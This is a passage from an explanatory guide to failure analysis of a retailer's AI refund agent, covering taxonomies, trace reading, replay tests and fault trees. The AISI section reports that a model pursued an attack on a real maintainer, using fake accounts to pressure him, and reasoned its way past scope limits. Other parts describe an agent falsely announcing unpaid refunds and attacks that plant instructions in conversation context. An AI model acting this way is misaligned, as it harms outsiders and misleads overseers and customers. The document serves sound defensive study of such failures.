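A trace is the full record of one case: the customer's message, the passages the policy search returned, each tool call with its response, and the reply. Of the four kinds of record, only the retailer's own traces concern this agent, this policy and these customers. They also include the cases that went well, so the team can work out what share of cases went wrong.

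Traces leave out what happens after the reply, such as whether the customer relied on a false promise or gave up. More seriously, they often don't show that anything went wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems in which several agents work together, reports that failed runs often finish without any clear error signal. If the retailer searched its logs for errors, it would find every timeout in the payments tool but miss the failure involving the coat.

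Somebody therefore has to read traces, and Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, shows what this involves. Roig read 900 of them, from three models that each attempted ten office-type tasks 30 times, such as extracting lines from a long file or querying a database. Roig started without categories, noted each pattern on its first appearance and watched for it to recur, then checked whether patterns from the later models also appeared in the earlier ones. Four recurred across the models:

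- acting before checking, for example guessing how a database is organised instead of looking
- replacing something missing with a plausible alternative
- drawing wrong conclusions from irrelevant data
- breaking down under load, with malformed tool calls or endless repetition

The three models are much less capable than those a retailer would rent today, so the list is more useful as a set of things to look for than as a forecast. Replacing something missing is the failure most relevant to refunds. If the order lookup doesn't return the coat that a customer describes, the agent might choose a similar coat, which is another way F2, refunding the wrong order, could happen. Roig's tasks all had known correct answers. The retailer doesn't have these for refunds, so a person who knows the policy has to decide what the right answer was.

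*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) helps estimate how many traces are enough to find failure modes. It sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels, then drew random samples of the runs and counted how many of the labels appeared in each.

| Failed traces sampled | Share of the 26 labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

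Fifty traces were also enough to find all the broader categories. But rare failures can still be serious. One of the last labels to appear was misreading a tool's output, which could be expensive for an agent with access to a payments tool.

These samples contained only failed runs, but most of the refund agent's cases are fine. As with repeated tests, a random sample can easily miss a rare failure. If a failure affects 0.1% of cases, 500 random traces give only a 39% chance of finding an example (1 minus 0.999 to the power of 500), and the team would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Starting with complaints, cases that customers reopened, and cases in which the agent called the same tool twice is more efficient, because these are more likely to contain failures. A sample chosen this way can reveal failure modes but can't show how common they are, so the team also needs a smaller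 random sample.

A language model can help with the reading. However, when *MAESTRO* had three further models judge the same answers using the same definitions of failure, they could still disagree about the detailed cause. The retailer could reasonably let a model flag odd-looking traces and have a person decide what goes into the register.

### Bug reports and research papers

A bug report typically contains an error message, some discussion and perhaps a fix. It records what stopped a developer from getting something to work, whereas a research paper records what the researchers set out to study. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts failures from both sources under a single scheme, so it is the best available evidence of how much the choice of record affects what an analyst finds.

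The study searched five years of research papers up to mid-2025 and extracted 397 records of failures. For bug reports, it narrowed about 7,000 GitHub search results to 467 issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) that contained at least one genuine agent failure. These yielded 1,196 episodes from 229 projects. An episode is the evidence for one occurrence of one failure, so a long discussion could supply several, but repeated descriptions of the same failure counted once.

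Li and colleagues first labelled the records from papers without a fixed list of labels. They merged labels that described the same mechanism and split a label if the failures under it differed in cause, signs or remedy. They then tried the labels on the GitHub episodes, adding a type only when several episodes showed a failure that no existing type covered. After every change, they reviewed the records they had already labelled. They ended up with 65 types in 16 families.

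Each episode also has a place on a grid of workflow stage by capability. The five stages translate easily to the refund agent:

| Stage | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Foundation: what the model brings from its training | The model understands some kinds of English less well |
| Interpreting the goal | The agent takes a request for an exchange as a request for a refund |
| Planning | The agent plans to pay first and look up the order afterwards |
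| Execution: calling tools and responding to the results | The agent enters the wrong order number in a payment order |
| Final response | The agent pays the right amount but tells the customer a different one |

The six capabilities are perception, learning (which includes knowledge and memory), reasoning, actuation (carrying out actions), self-regulation (monitoring and recovery) and interaction with people or other agents. The wrong order number, for example, is classified under the execution stage and the actuation capability. When the evidence showed how a failure began, annotators chose the stage that introduced the defect rather than the stage where it became visible. They also recorded whether the agent, something outside it or both were responsible.

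To find out whether other people would apply the labels in the same way, a second annotator independently labelled 150 GitHub episodes and 80 records from papers. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

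| Source | Responsibility | Stage | Capability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Papers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

If chance alone would produce agreement on 10% of episodes, a kappa of 0.65 means the two annotators chose the same type for just under 70% of them. This is respectable for a list of 65 types, but nearly a third of the labels might change with a different annotator. In a pilot, before Li and colleagues tightened the definitions, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4. The retailer can expect similarly low agreement at first if two of its staff label traces without written rules for borderline cases.

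The two sources gave very different pictures:

| Failure type | Share of GitHub episodes | Share of records from papers |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or interface fails | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Badly formatted input | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Planning failure | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Failure to generalise | 0.1% | 4.3% |

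On the grid, the cell for execution and actuation contains 64.8% of the GitHub episodes but only 14.1% of the records from papers. Papers cover planning much more than bug reports do, so the attention an analyst gives to planning would depend on which source they read.

Li and colleagues' shares describe what people reported in two collections, not how often failures occur in deployed agents. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that tools fail often in practice and plans rarely do. They point out that public bug reports expose problems with execution more readily than an agent's internal decisions. A broken tool produces an error message that a developer can paste into a report, whereas a poor plan may produce a plausible result that nobody questions.

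The execution stage accounts for 77.3% of GitHub episodes and 30.7% of records from papers, but the choice of search words may have widened this gap. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for words such as "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash", none of which they used to search for papers. They also checked whether a few busy projects were responsible. The gap of about 47 points never fell below 43 when they left out the ten largest projects or capped how much each could contribute, but these checks couldn't correct for the difference in search words.

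Most of the evidence dates from before the autumn of 2025, so Li and colleagues also tested their finished list of failure types on 12 papers from July 2025 to September 2026. Of the 69 failures in those papers, 68 fitted an existing type, so the list still works well, at least for failures reported in research. They did not run an equivalent test on newer bug reports, and better models may since have changed how common each type is, for example by misusing tools less often.

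### MAST and its limits

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2025, covers systems in which several AI agents work together. The researchers read traces from these systems and counted a run as a failure if it didn't achieve the intended task. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification or system design, agents working at cross purposes, and faults in checking or ending the work. They don't claim that the list is complete. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces reached a kappa of 0.88, which is higher than any figure in the Li study but comes from a very small sample. The researchers then used a language model to label more traces.

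Li and colleagues compared their own list with MAST. All 14 MAST modes had at least one counterpart among their 65 types, but 63% of GitHub episodes and 67% of records from papers belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Most of what MAST lacks concerns tools, running software and the surrounding environment, though it distinguishes kinds of coordination failure more finely than their list does. The 63% is approximate. When they examined 50 random episodes individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, whereas their comparison of types had suggested 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. They were also assessing a rival to their own taxonomy. Even so, a team that used only MAST for the refund agent would probably miss many failures, including any like F4, the double payment after a timeout.

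A taxonomy works best for the kind of system it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different owners and keep their information private. Some of their failures were not in MAST because they can happen only between agents with different owners. Three MAST modes (losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps) didn't arise, because each agent kept its own record. If customers start sending their own AI agents to claim refunds, the retailer will have this kind of system.

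A MAST label can also describe behaviour that does no harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the labels to both successful and failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, while incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Someone who read only the failed runs would have blamed repeated steps as readily as incorrect verification. The retailer can avoid this mistake by reading some traces of correct refunds before it adds a pattern to the register.

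### What the other catalogues classify

Microsoft developed its taxonomy for agents through FMEA, the method that the retailer is using. According to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the company's staff analysed both existing and expected agents. A year of staged attacks on real systems led to a second version, described in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). One new category is session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces information early in a conversation that skews later decisions, although no single step looks wrong. For example, a customer might mention in her first message that the coat was "exempt from the usual rules", then ask for the refund ten messages later. Most of the new categories involve an attacker, so they are less useful for finding honest mistakes.

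Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, deal with groups of agents under one organisation's control. They describe six failure modes:

- errors that spread from one agent to the next
- misunderstandings between agents
- agents built on similar models that fail on the same inputs
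- agents that reinforce each other's errors
- agents with wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want
- agents whose separate goals add up to a poor result for the organisation

They leave out how serious each failure would be because that depends on the deployment, so the retailer would have to work out the effects itself. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 failure modes from the literature for both single-model and multi-agent systems. One is output that is valid in form but breaks a company's business rules, which fairly describes the coat refund.

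The AI Risk Repository has a much wider scope. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides the repository's entries, which come from existing frameworks, into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from privacy to environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. Slattery's *The AI risk repository* (2026) gives the current number of entries, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) covers the most recent numbered version. The group also uses language models to sort entries from the AI Incident Database into the repository's categories, because there are too many for people to review (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). This makes it easier to find incidents of a given kind, but the analyst still needs to read the reports.

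| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Entries | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A mechanism by which an agent's work fails | 65 | October 2026 |
| MAST | A pattern in failed runs of several agents | 14 | 2025 |
| Microsoft | A way in which an agent fails, often under attack | Seven more than in 2025 | 2.0, June 2026 |
| Reid and colleagues | A way in which a group of agents fails | 6 | July 2025 |
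| Slattery (AI Risk Repository) | A risk that another framework names | 1,725 | 4, December 2025 |
| Atherton (AI Incident Database) | A reported event | Numbered to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | Continuous |

### From a catalogue entry to a failure mode

The retailer has to check each of these entries against its own system before adding it to the register. Microsoft suggests asking whether each category can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. The retailer can make the first question more precise by naming the function that would fail and describing a case that breaks that function's requirement. If the case is clearly unacceptable but breaks no requirement, a requirement is missing, as happened with both modes below.

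One subdomain of the AI Risk Repository is unequal performance across groups. The refund agent's customers differ most obviously in how they write. Suppose two customers return the same coat within 30 days because the zip has broken. One writes, "The zip broke the first time I wore it." The other writes, "Zip is broke since first day, I want give back." The agent refunds the first and tells the second that normal wear isn't covered. The resulting failure mode is **F5**, in which the agent refuses valid claims more often when customers write in second-language English.

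Refusing a valid claim already breaks a requirement, but no single refusal can establish F5, because the agent refuses some fluent customers too. The retailer needs an additional requirement that the agent refuse the same share of valid claims however fluent the customer's English is. Suppose the agent receives 6,000 valid claims a day, 1,000 of them in second-language English, and refuses 4% of those (40 claims) and 1% of the rest (50 claims). The overall refusal rate is 1.5%, which would give a manager little reason to suspect that one group is four times as likely to be refused.

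The failure would also be hard to find in the records. Nothing crashes, so nobody files a bug report, and each refusal is too minor to make the news. The traces contain the evidence, but the retailer doesn't know which customers are writing in a second language, and guessing from their names would be unreliable and objectionable. A cleaner approach is to write the same claims in native and second-language English and compare the agent's decisions.

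In **F6**, the agent reports a refund that was never paid. The team derives it from the largest type in the GitHub evidence, the failure of an external tool. A tool failure is not yet a failure mode of the refund agent, since a ten-minute outage of the payments tool might only cause a delay. The team has to ask what the agent would do next. It might repeat the payment order, which could lead to F4. Or it might tell the customer that her $140 is on its way and close the case, which is F6. The customer then waits for money that isn't coming, and when she complains, the first thing staff find is a message saying that the agent has paid her.

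The existing requirement for replies covers only the rules that the agent states. A second requirement is needed, that the agent may tell a customer it has paid a refund only if the payments tool has confirmed the payment. The retailer can check this in its logs by listing every reply that announces a refund and looking for a matching payment. Suppose the agent announced 5,000 refunds in one day and 4,988 have a matching payment. Somebody then reads the traces for the other 12. Some may be late payments and some may be payments on the wrong order (F2), but any announced refund that the retailer never paid is a case of F6.

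Many entries will be duplicates. MAST includes the failure to ask for clarification, which for this agent means choosing between two possible orders without asking the customer. The result is F2 again, so the team keeps that number and adds a row for the new mechanism. Microsoft's taxonomy and Vinay's both list instructions hidden in outside content, and both entries belong under F3. Sometimes one entry has to be split. The AI Risk Repository has a single subdomain for false or misleading information, which covers both an invented policy (F1) and an invented payment (F6). It makes sense to keep these separate because F1 needs a check against the policy and F6 needs a check against the payments record.

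The number of catalogues that list a failure does not show how well established it is, because ten listings may go back to one observation. Several of Vinay's modes use MAST's labels word for word, and the AI Risk Repository consists entirely of entries taken from other sources.

The team also records the entries that it rejects, with a reason and a condition for looking at them again:

| Entry | Decision | Reason | Look again if |
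|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reinforce each other's errors (Reid and colleagues) | Not applicable | One agent handles each case | A second agent joins the decision |
| Agents on similar models fail together (Reid and colleagues) | Not applicable | Staff, not a model, review refunds | The retailer uses a model to check refunds |
| Attack through images or screen content (Microsoft) | Not applicable | The agent receives only text | Customers can attach photos |
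| Environmental harm (AI Risk Repository) | Outside this analysis | It is a real effect, but it breaks none of the agent's requirements | The retailer sets a limit on energy use |

"Outside this analysis" needs its own label because the harm may well occur, and somebody else at the retailer may have to deal with it. The last column helps catch changes that seem too small to justify a new analysis. For example, letting customers attach a photo of a broken zip would give attackers a new place to hide instructions, even though it would look like a minor improvement.

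The register gains two rows:

| No. | Function | Failure mode | Effect | Existing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | Decide | Refuses valid claims more often when customers write in second-language English | Customers lose money they are owed, and one group loses more often | None. Staff review a sample of refunds, not of refusals. |
| F6 | Reply | Reports a refund that was never paid | The customer waits for money that isn't coming, and the case looks closed | None. A refund that was never paid is not among the refunds that staff sample. |

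## Tracing a failure to its mechanism

The register now has six failure modes, but the retailer hasn't yet tested what causes any of them. An error message is rarely enough to identify the cause, because mechanisms that need different repairs can produce the same symptom.

Suppose the refund agent's log says "refund call failed" for a $140 coat. Here are three ways that could happen:

| Mechanism | What the trace shows | Has the customer received the money? | Repair |
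|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a wrong argument, such as the order number in the field for the amount | A request that the payments tool rejects | No | Check each argument before sending the request |
| The payments service is down | A valid request and no reply | No | Wait and try again |
| The service pays, but its reply is malformed and nobody checks it | A valid request and a reply that the agent's software can't read | Yes | Check the format of replies, and look up the payment before doing anything else |

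Retrying is the right response to an outage. It doesn't help when an argument is wrong, and after a malformed reply it pays the customer a second time. An engineer who mistakes a malformed reply for an outage will therefore create F4, the double payment. Li and colleagues, who label each failure by whether the agent or something outside it was responsible, give a similar pair of examples. An agent that keeps repeating a failed call without using the error message needs a retry limit, whereas an agent that sends a valid request to a service whose interface has changed needs better monitoring of that service.

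### The levels at which mechanisms lie

It helps to sort the possible mechanisms by the part of the system where they arise, since this usually determines who can repair them.

| Level | Example | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, even when it should have stopped | The model's supplier |
| Model behaviour | The model receives the message "payment failed" and tells the customer that the money is on its way | The supplier, though the retailer can add checks |
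| Instructions and retrieved data | The policy search leaves out the final-sale clause | The retailer |
| Orchestration, meaning the software that passes text and results between the model and its tools | The software shortens an error message until it looks like a confirmation | The retailer |
| Tools and infrastructure | The payments service stops responding, or the agent's server restarts | The retailer and its hosting company |
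| Human use | Staff approve a large refund from the agent's summary without opening the order | The retailer |

When several agents work together, orchestration includes what they pass to one another. Reid and colleagues stress that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group.

Causes in the model's training are the hardest to establish from outside, but the retailer can usually stop tracing the failure at the model's behaviour, because it couldn't change the training.

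### Tests that separate rival mechanisms

A trace shows the order of events, which is often not enough to show what caused what. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for an executed counterfactual, which means running the case again with the suspected cause changed.

Before changing anything, the team should replay the case unchanged. The replays need the same version of the model, and they need simulated tools so that no money moves. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds the final-sale coat in 30 of 50 replays and, in the other 20, asks whether the item was on final sale. One clean run after a repair would then be weak evidence that the repair worked, since 40% of runs are clean without it. If the repair had no effect, five clean runs in a row would happen only about 1% of the time (0.4 to the power of 5).

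The team then **replays the trace with one change**, adding the missing final-sale clause to the retrieved passages. If wrong refunds fall from 30 in 50 to 1 in 50, the missing clause accounts for nearly all of them. If they fall only to 25, something else is probably responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a program that works similarly. It has the same model regenerate one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its validation used artificial cases with known answers, so its accuracy on real failures is less certain.

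A change that prevents the failure does not necessarily identify its cause. An instruction never to refund coats would also produce 50 clean replays. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it rescues the run, acknowledges that an effective intervention need not coincide with the earliest cause. The coat refund went through a search, a decision and a payment, and correcting any of the three would have saved the $140. *SIRCA* (2026) notes that effects on the final outcome are often not enough to tell the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on. The analyst therefore also has to look for the first step that broke a requirement, which in this case was the search.

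**Removing a component** tests whether the failure depends on it. If the agent still refunds the coat without its summary of the customer's earlier messages, the summary isn't necessary for the failure. If the agent no longer refunds the coat, the result is harder to interpret, because removing the summary also shortens the model's input, which could affect the decision too.

**Injecting a fault** works in the other direction, by breaking one thing in a case that normally succeeds. It can show that a lost confirmation is able to cause a double payment, but only last Tuesday's records can show whether it caused the one that day. *AgenTracer* (2025) used both directions to build training data, inserting faults into successful runs and correcting steps in failed ones. The resulting data has more than 2,000 runs, each paired with the step that decided the outcome.

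### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

The most thorough public example of these tests concerns a much more serious failure than a refund. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking ability of AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, so a tester who ran it only two or three times could easily have seen nothing wrong.

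The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas" belonging to the test, so an honest mistake was an obvious explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They asked whether the model lacked information about the maintainer, and whether its conclusion was a reasonable reading of the information it had. They also considered whether a general lack of ability could explain its errors.

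When a long task produces more text than a model can take in, the software normally replaces the earlier part with a summary. For their replays, the investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. They ran 25 replays per model at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer.

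With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. When the investigators also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. That is still worrying, but the drop from 25 suggests that an explicit prohibition has much more effect than facts about the victim. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had not instructed the models to avoid the internet, so the lack of a clear rule may well have contributed.

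The model's conclusion doesn't look like a reasonable inference either. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification in the models' answers. In one common kind, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such a file. Every invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid justifications, which is evidence against lack of ability as the cause. The investigators concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which a conclusion's usefulness for finishing the task influences whether the model reaches it.

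A further evaluation, with 100 simulated scenarios, shows why analysts should also explain why a failure didn't occur. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave differently where attacking is easier. The result for Opus 5.5 is also uncertain, because newer Anthropic models more often suspect that someone is testing their alignment.

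The replays left other matters open:

- The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim". The investigators replaced them with neutral wording in every replay, so they showed that the model attacks without those words, but not how much the words contributed in July.
- The gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether an attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear in only three of the models.
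- They suspect that training favoured reasoning that allows tasks to continue, but they had no detailed information about the training.

The claim that the model's reasoning is biased is thus well supported, though part of the evidence is the model's own written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answers. The explanation of how training caused the bias is still a hypothesis.

### Fault trees

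The model's reasoning was necessary for the incident, but so were other causes. A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of causes are enough to produce a failure. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works downwards, joining causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough.

For an attack on an outsider during a test, the top of the tree is an AND of three conditions: the agent has a route to the real internet, it chooses to attack, and nothing stops it. The first condition has an OR beneath it, because the route can be deliberate or accidental. UK AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, as part of what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions". In the four separate incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers told Claude that it had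 no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. For the second condition, the choice to attack, Anthropic found both biased reasoning and recklessness.

Blocking any one branch of an AND prevents the failure, so the best repair may be at a different level from the most interesting cause. UK AISI can't retrain Mythos 5, but it can close the route to the internet. It supports this approach in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), where it insists that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

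Fault trees can also include probabilities. If two causes under an AND are independent and occur in 1% and 10% of cases, they occur together in 0.1% of cases. The true figure can be much higher if they share a cause, such as a network fault that delays payment confirmations and also disables the program that looks for duplicate payments.

### Automatic failure attribution

Replays take time to set up, so researchers are trying to automate the diagnosis. In automatic failure attribution, a program receives the transcript of a failed run and predicts which agent and which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines agent accuracy as the share of failures for which the program identifies the right agent, and step accuracy as the share for which it identifies the right step. Identifying the agent is easier, since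 an agent may act many times in one run. For a system with a single agent, such as the retailer's, agent accuracy is always 100%, so only step accuracy is useful.

Current methods are worse at identifying the step that caused a failure than the agent responsible. Research on step accuracy began with the 2025 Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failed runs from two agent systems built on GPT-4o, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes. *ReplayRCA* (October 2026) still describes the step accuracies reported on that dataset as low. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, from the same month, found step accuracy markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it compared, including its own, which located steps best. Speed has improved more clearly. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) used a small specialised program that located steps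 better than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

The data are also limited. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) calls Who&When small and lacking in variety, but in May 2026 it was still the only academic dataset in which people had labelled the steps. Its successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). The error's location is therefore known, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *BLADE* (2026) made its test more realistic by removing data that gave away the location of inserted errors and withholding the correct answers to the tasks, which the retailer wouldn't have either.

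Even people can mean different things by the step that caused a failure. In Who&When, human annotators labeled the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looked for the origin of the failure, meaning the earliest deviation that led to it, and classified 40 of 95 origins (42%) as decisions. For now, the retailer could use an attribution program to suggest which step to inspect first, but shouldn't enter its output in the mechanism column without a replay.

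### When a restart breaks a correct agent

Some failures begin outside the agent's steps. Companies commonly run agents in containers, which are packages of software that a hosting platform can stop and replace at any time. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, studied how this affects agents built with LangGraph, a popular framework. After a stop signal, LangGraph's production server allows running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but the container platform Docker ends the process after 10 seconds by default. Both behave as documented. All eight deployments in which the researchers could check this setting kept the 10-second default, so a routine stop can cut off an agent that is working correctly.

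The researchers used the documentation to derive 14 guarantees that a deployment should provide, then examined 433 open-source agent systems. Of the 265 that needed to keep information between requests, 37.4% would lose it in a restart and 41.5% would lose it when the platform replaced the container. The researchers counted a guarantee as broken only if the files showed that it was, and otherwise marked it "not decidable", so the true rates may be higher.

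The researchers then ran 12 of the systems and injected faults. Every system used the same model with its randomness setting at zero, so differences between systems were unlikely to come from the model. A program between each system and the model could delay a request for up to 60 seconds, which let the researchers interrupt a task halfway through. They tried each fault three times and counted a result as conclusive only if at least two attempts were valid and all valid attempts agreed. Of 16 predicted failures, 14 occurred. In all seven conclusive tests where they expected the system to cope, it did. Both wrong predictions involved the same system, whose ready-made software included safeguards that its public files didn't show.

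The researchers predicted each failure before causing it, which is strong evidence for the mechanisms. They chose the 12 systems to cover as many guarantees as possible, so the results don't show how often restarts harm agents in practice.

The finding most directly relevant to refunds is that an agent resuming after an interruption repeats the step it was on. If that step was a payment, the customer may receive the money twice. Developers in five projects fixed this kind of fault by attaching an identifier to each external action, so that a repeated request can be recognised and ignored.

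### Established, probable or unknown

The register needs a consistent way to record how well the team understands each mechanism. A workable rule is:

- **Established:** records of a real case show the mechanism at work, changing the suspected cause in repeated runs changes how often the failure occurs, and the evidence rules out the plausible rivals.
- **Probable:** records or tests favour one mechanism, but a plausible rival remains or the team can't vary the cause.
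- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't favour any mechanism.

The status applies to the mechanism, so the existence of a failure mode can be certain even when its mechanism is unknown. The status applies only to the system in question.

### Tracing F4 and F6

All the figures for the refund agent here are invented. Suppose the retailer finds 30 refunds in a month that it paid twice. The fault tree looks like this:

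- The retailer pays one refund twice (OR)
  - Two orders lead to two payments (AND)
    - The first order succeeds
    - A second order follows (OR)
      - The confirmation doesn't arrive in time, so the agent tries again
      - The server restarts during the payment step, so the agent repeats it
    - The payments tool accepts the second order
  - One order leads to two payments

The engineers test the first group of causes on a copy of the system with no real money:

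| Test | Runs ending in two payments |
|---|---|
| The confirmation arrives normally | 0 of 50 |
| Engineers block the confirmation | 38 of 50 |
| Engineers restart the server after the payment but before the agent saves the confirmation | 50 of 50 |
| Both faults again, with a tool that refuses repeated orders | 0 of 100 |

In 24 of the 30 real cases, the trace shows a timeout followed by a second order. In another four, the hosting company's log shows a restart between the two orders. Both mechanisms are established. The last two cases each contain only one order, so the tool or the bank must have paid it twice, but the team can't tell which, and the mechanism remains unknown. A tool that refuses repeated orders won't necessarily prevent this kind of failure.

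For the repair to work, the identifier has to come from the refund itself. If the agent creates a new identifier for each attempt, the tool will treat the second attempt as a new refund and pay it.

For F6, the team returns to the 12 announced refunds without a matching payment. Five turn out to be late payments and three are payments on the wrong order, which leaves four that the retailer never paid. In three of these, the payments tool returned a long error message, but the agent's software kept only the first line, "Request received". Another suspect is an instruction to end every approved case with a friendly confirmation. The team replays each of the three traces 50 times per condition:

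| Condition | False announcements |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 131 of 150 |
| Without the instruction to confirm | 128 of 150 |
| With the full error message | 2 of 150 |

The shortened message is an established mechanism, and the instruction makes little or no difference. In the fourth case, the model told the customer that the money was on its way even though it had received the message "Payment failed". The team replays that trace 200 times without reproducing the false statement. The two false announcements in the last row of the table suggest that the model occasionally misreports a clear error, but nobody has found anything that makes this more or less likely, so this mechanism is only probable.

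| No. | Mechanism | Level | Status | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F4a | The agent repeats an order after a lost confirmation | Orchestration, tools and infrastructure | Established | The tool refuses repeated orders |
| F4b | The agent repeats the payment step after a restart | Orchestration, tools and infrastructure | Established | The same |
| F4c | One order leads to two payments | Tools and infrastructure | Unknown | Compare the tool's records with the bank's |
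| F6a | The software cuts an error message short | Orchestration | Established | Pass on the full message |
| F6b | The model misreports a clear error | Model behaviour | Probable | Hold back any announcement until the tool confirms the payment |

The repair for F6b would also prevent F6a, because it doesn't depend on why the agent treats the payment as made. The retailer could therefore introduce that repair first, without waiting to learn why the model misreports errors.

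## Mapping failure modes to the NIST AI RMF and other frameworks

The register's column for framework references is still empty. An auditor or a large business customer is more likely to ask the retailer how it manages third-party risk, or whether it follows the NIST AI RMF, than to ask about F4. The references let staff answer those questions from the register. Filling in the column also makes the team compare its own list with lists that others wrote for other purposes, which sometimes reveals a gap.

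### The four functions

The AI RMF dates from January 2023. According to NIST (2023), it suits organisations of any size in any sector. Its central part, set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes in a sentence or two something an organisation should have in place.

The Govern function covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and it applies across the other three functions. The organisation uses Map to establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, Measure to test and monitor the system, and Manage to decide which risks to deal with and how. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist. It expects most users to begin with Map once Govern is in place, but they may take the functions in any order and choose the subcategories that suit them.

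The retailer's analysis already covers a good part of the framework:

| Step of the analysis | Subcategories | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Set the boundary and write requirements | Map 1.1, 1.6, 3.3 | Purpose, users, requirements and scope |
| List the parts that others supply | Map 4.1, 4.2 | Risks and controls for each component, including third-party ones |
| List failure modes and their effects | Map 3.2, 5.1 | The cost of errors, and the likelihood and size of each impact |
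| Test mechanisms and measure failure rates | Measure 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 | Records of tests, realistic test conditions, and proof that the system is valid and reliable |
| Watch the agent in use | Measure 2.4, 3.1 | Monitoring of the system and its components, and tracking of new risks |
| Rank the failure modes | Manage 1.2 | Priorities |
| Choose repairs and record what remains | Manage 1.3, 1.4 | Mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting each risk, and the risk left over |
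| Give each row an owner | Govern 2.1 | Roles and lines of communication |

FMEA matches the AI RMF only loosely in places. Map 5.1 includes the likelihood of each impact, so an organisation first estimates frequency under Map, before it tests anything under Measure. Manage 1.2 ranks risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, but leaves out FMEA's detection rating. A team that used Manage 1.2 alone could therefore rank a hard-to-detect failure, such as a wrongly paid refund, too low.

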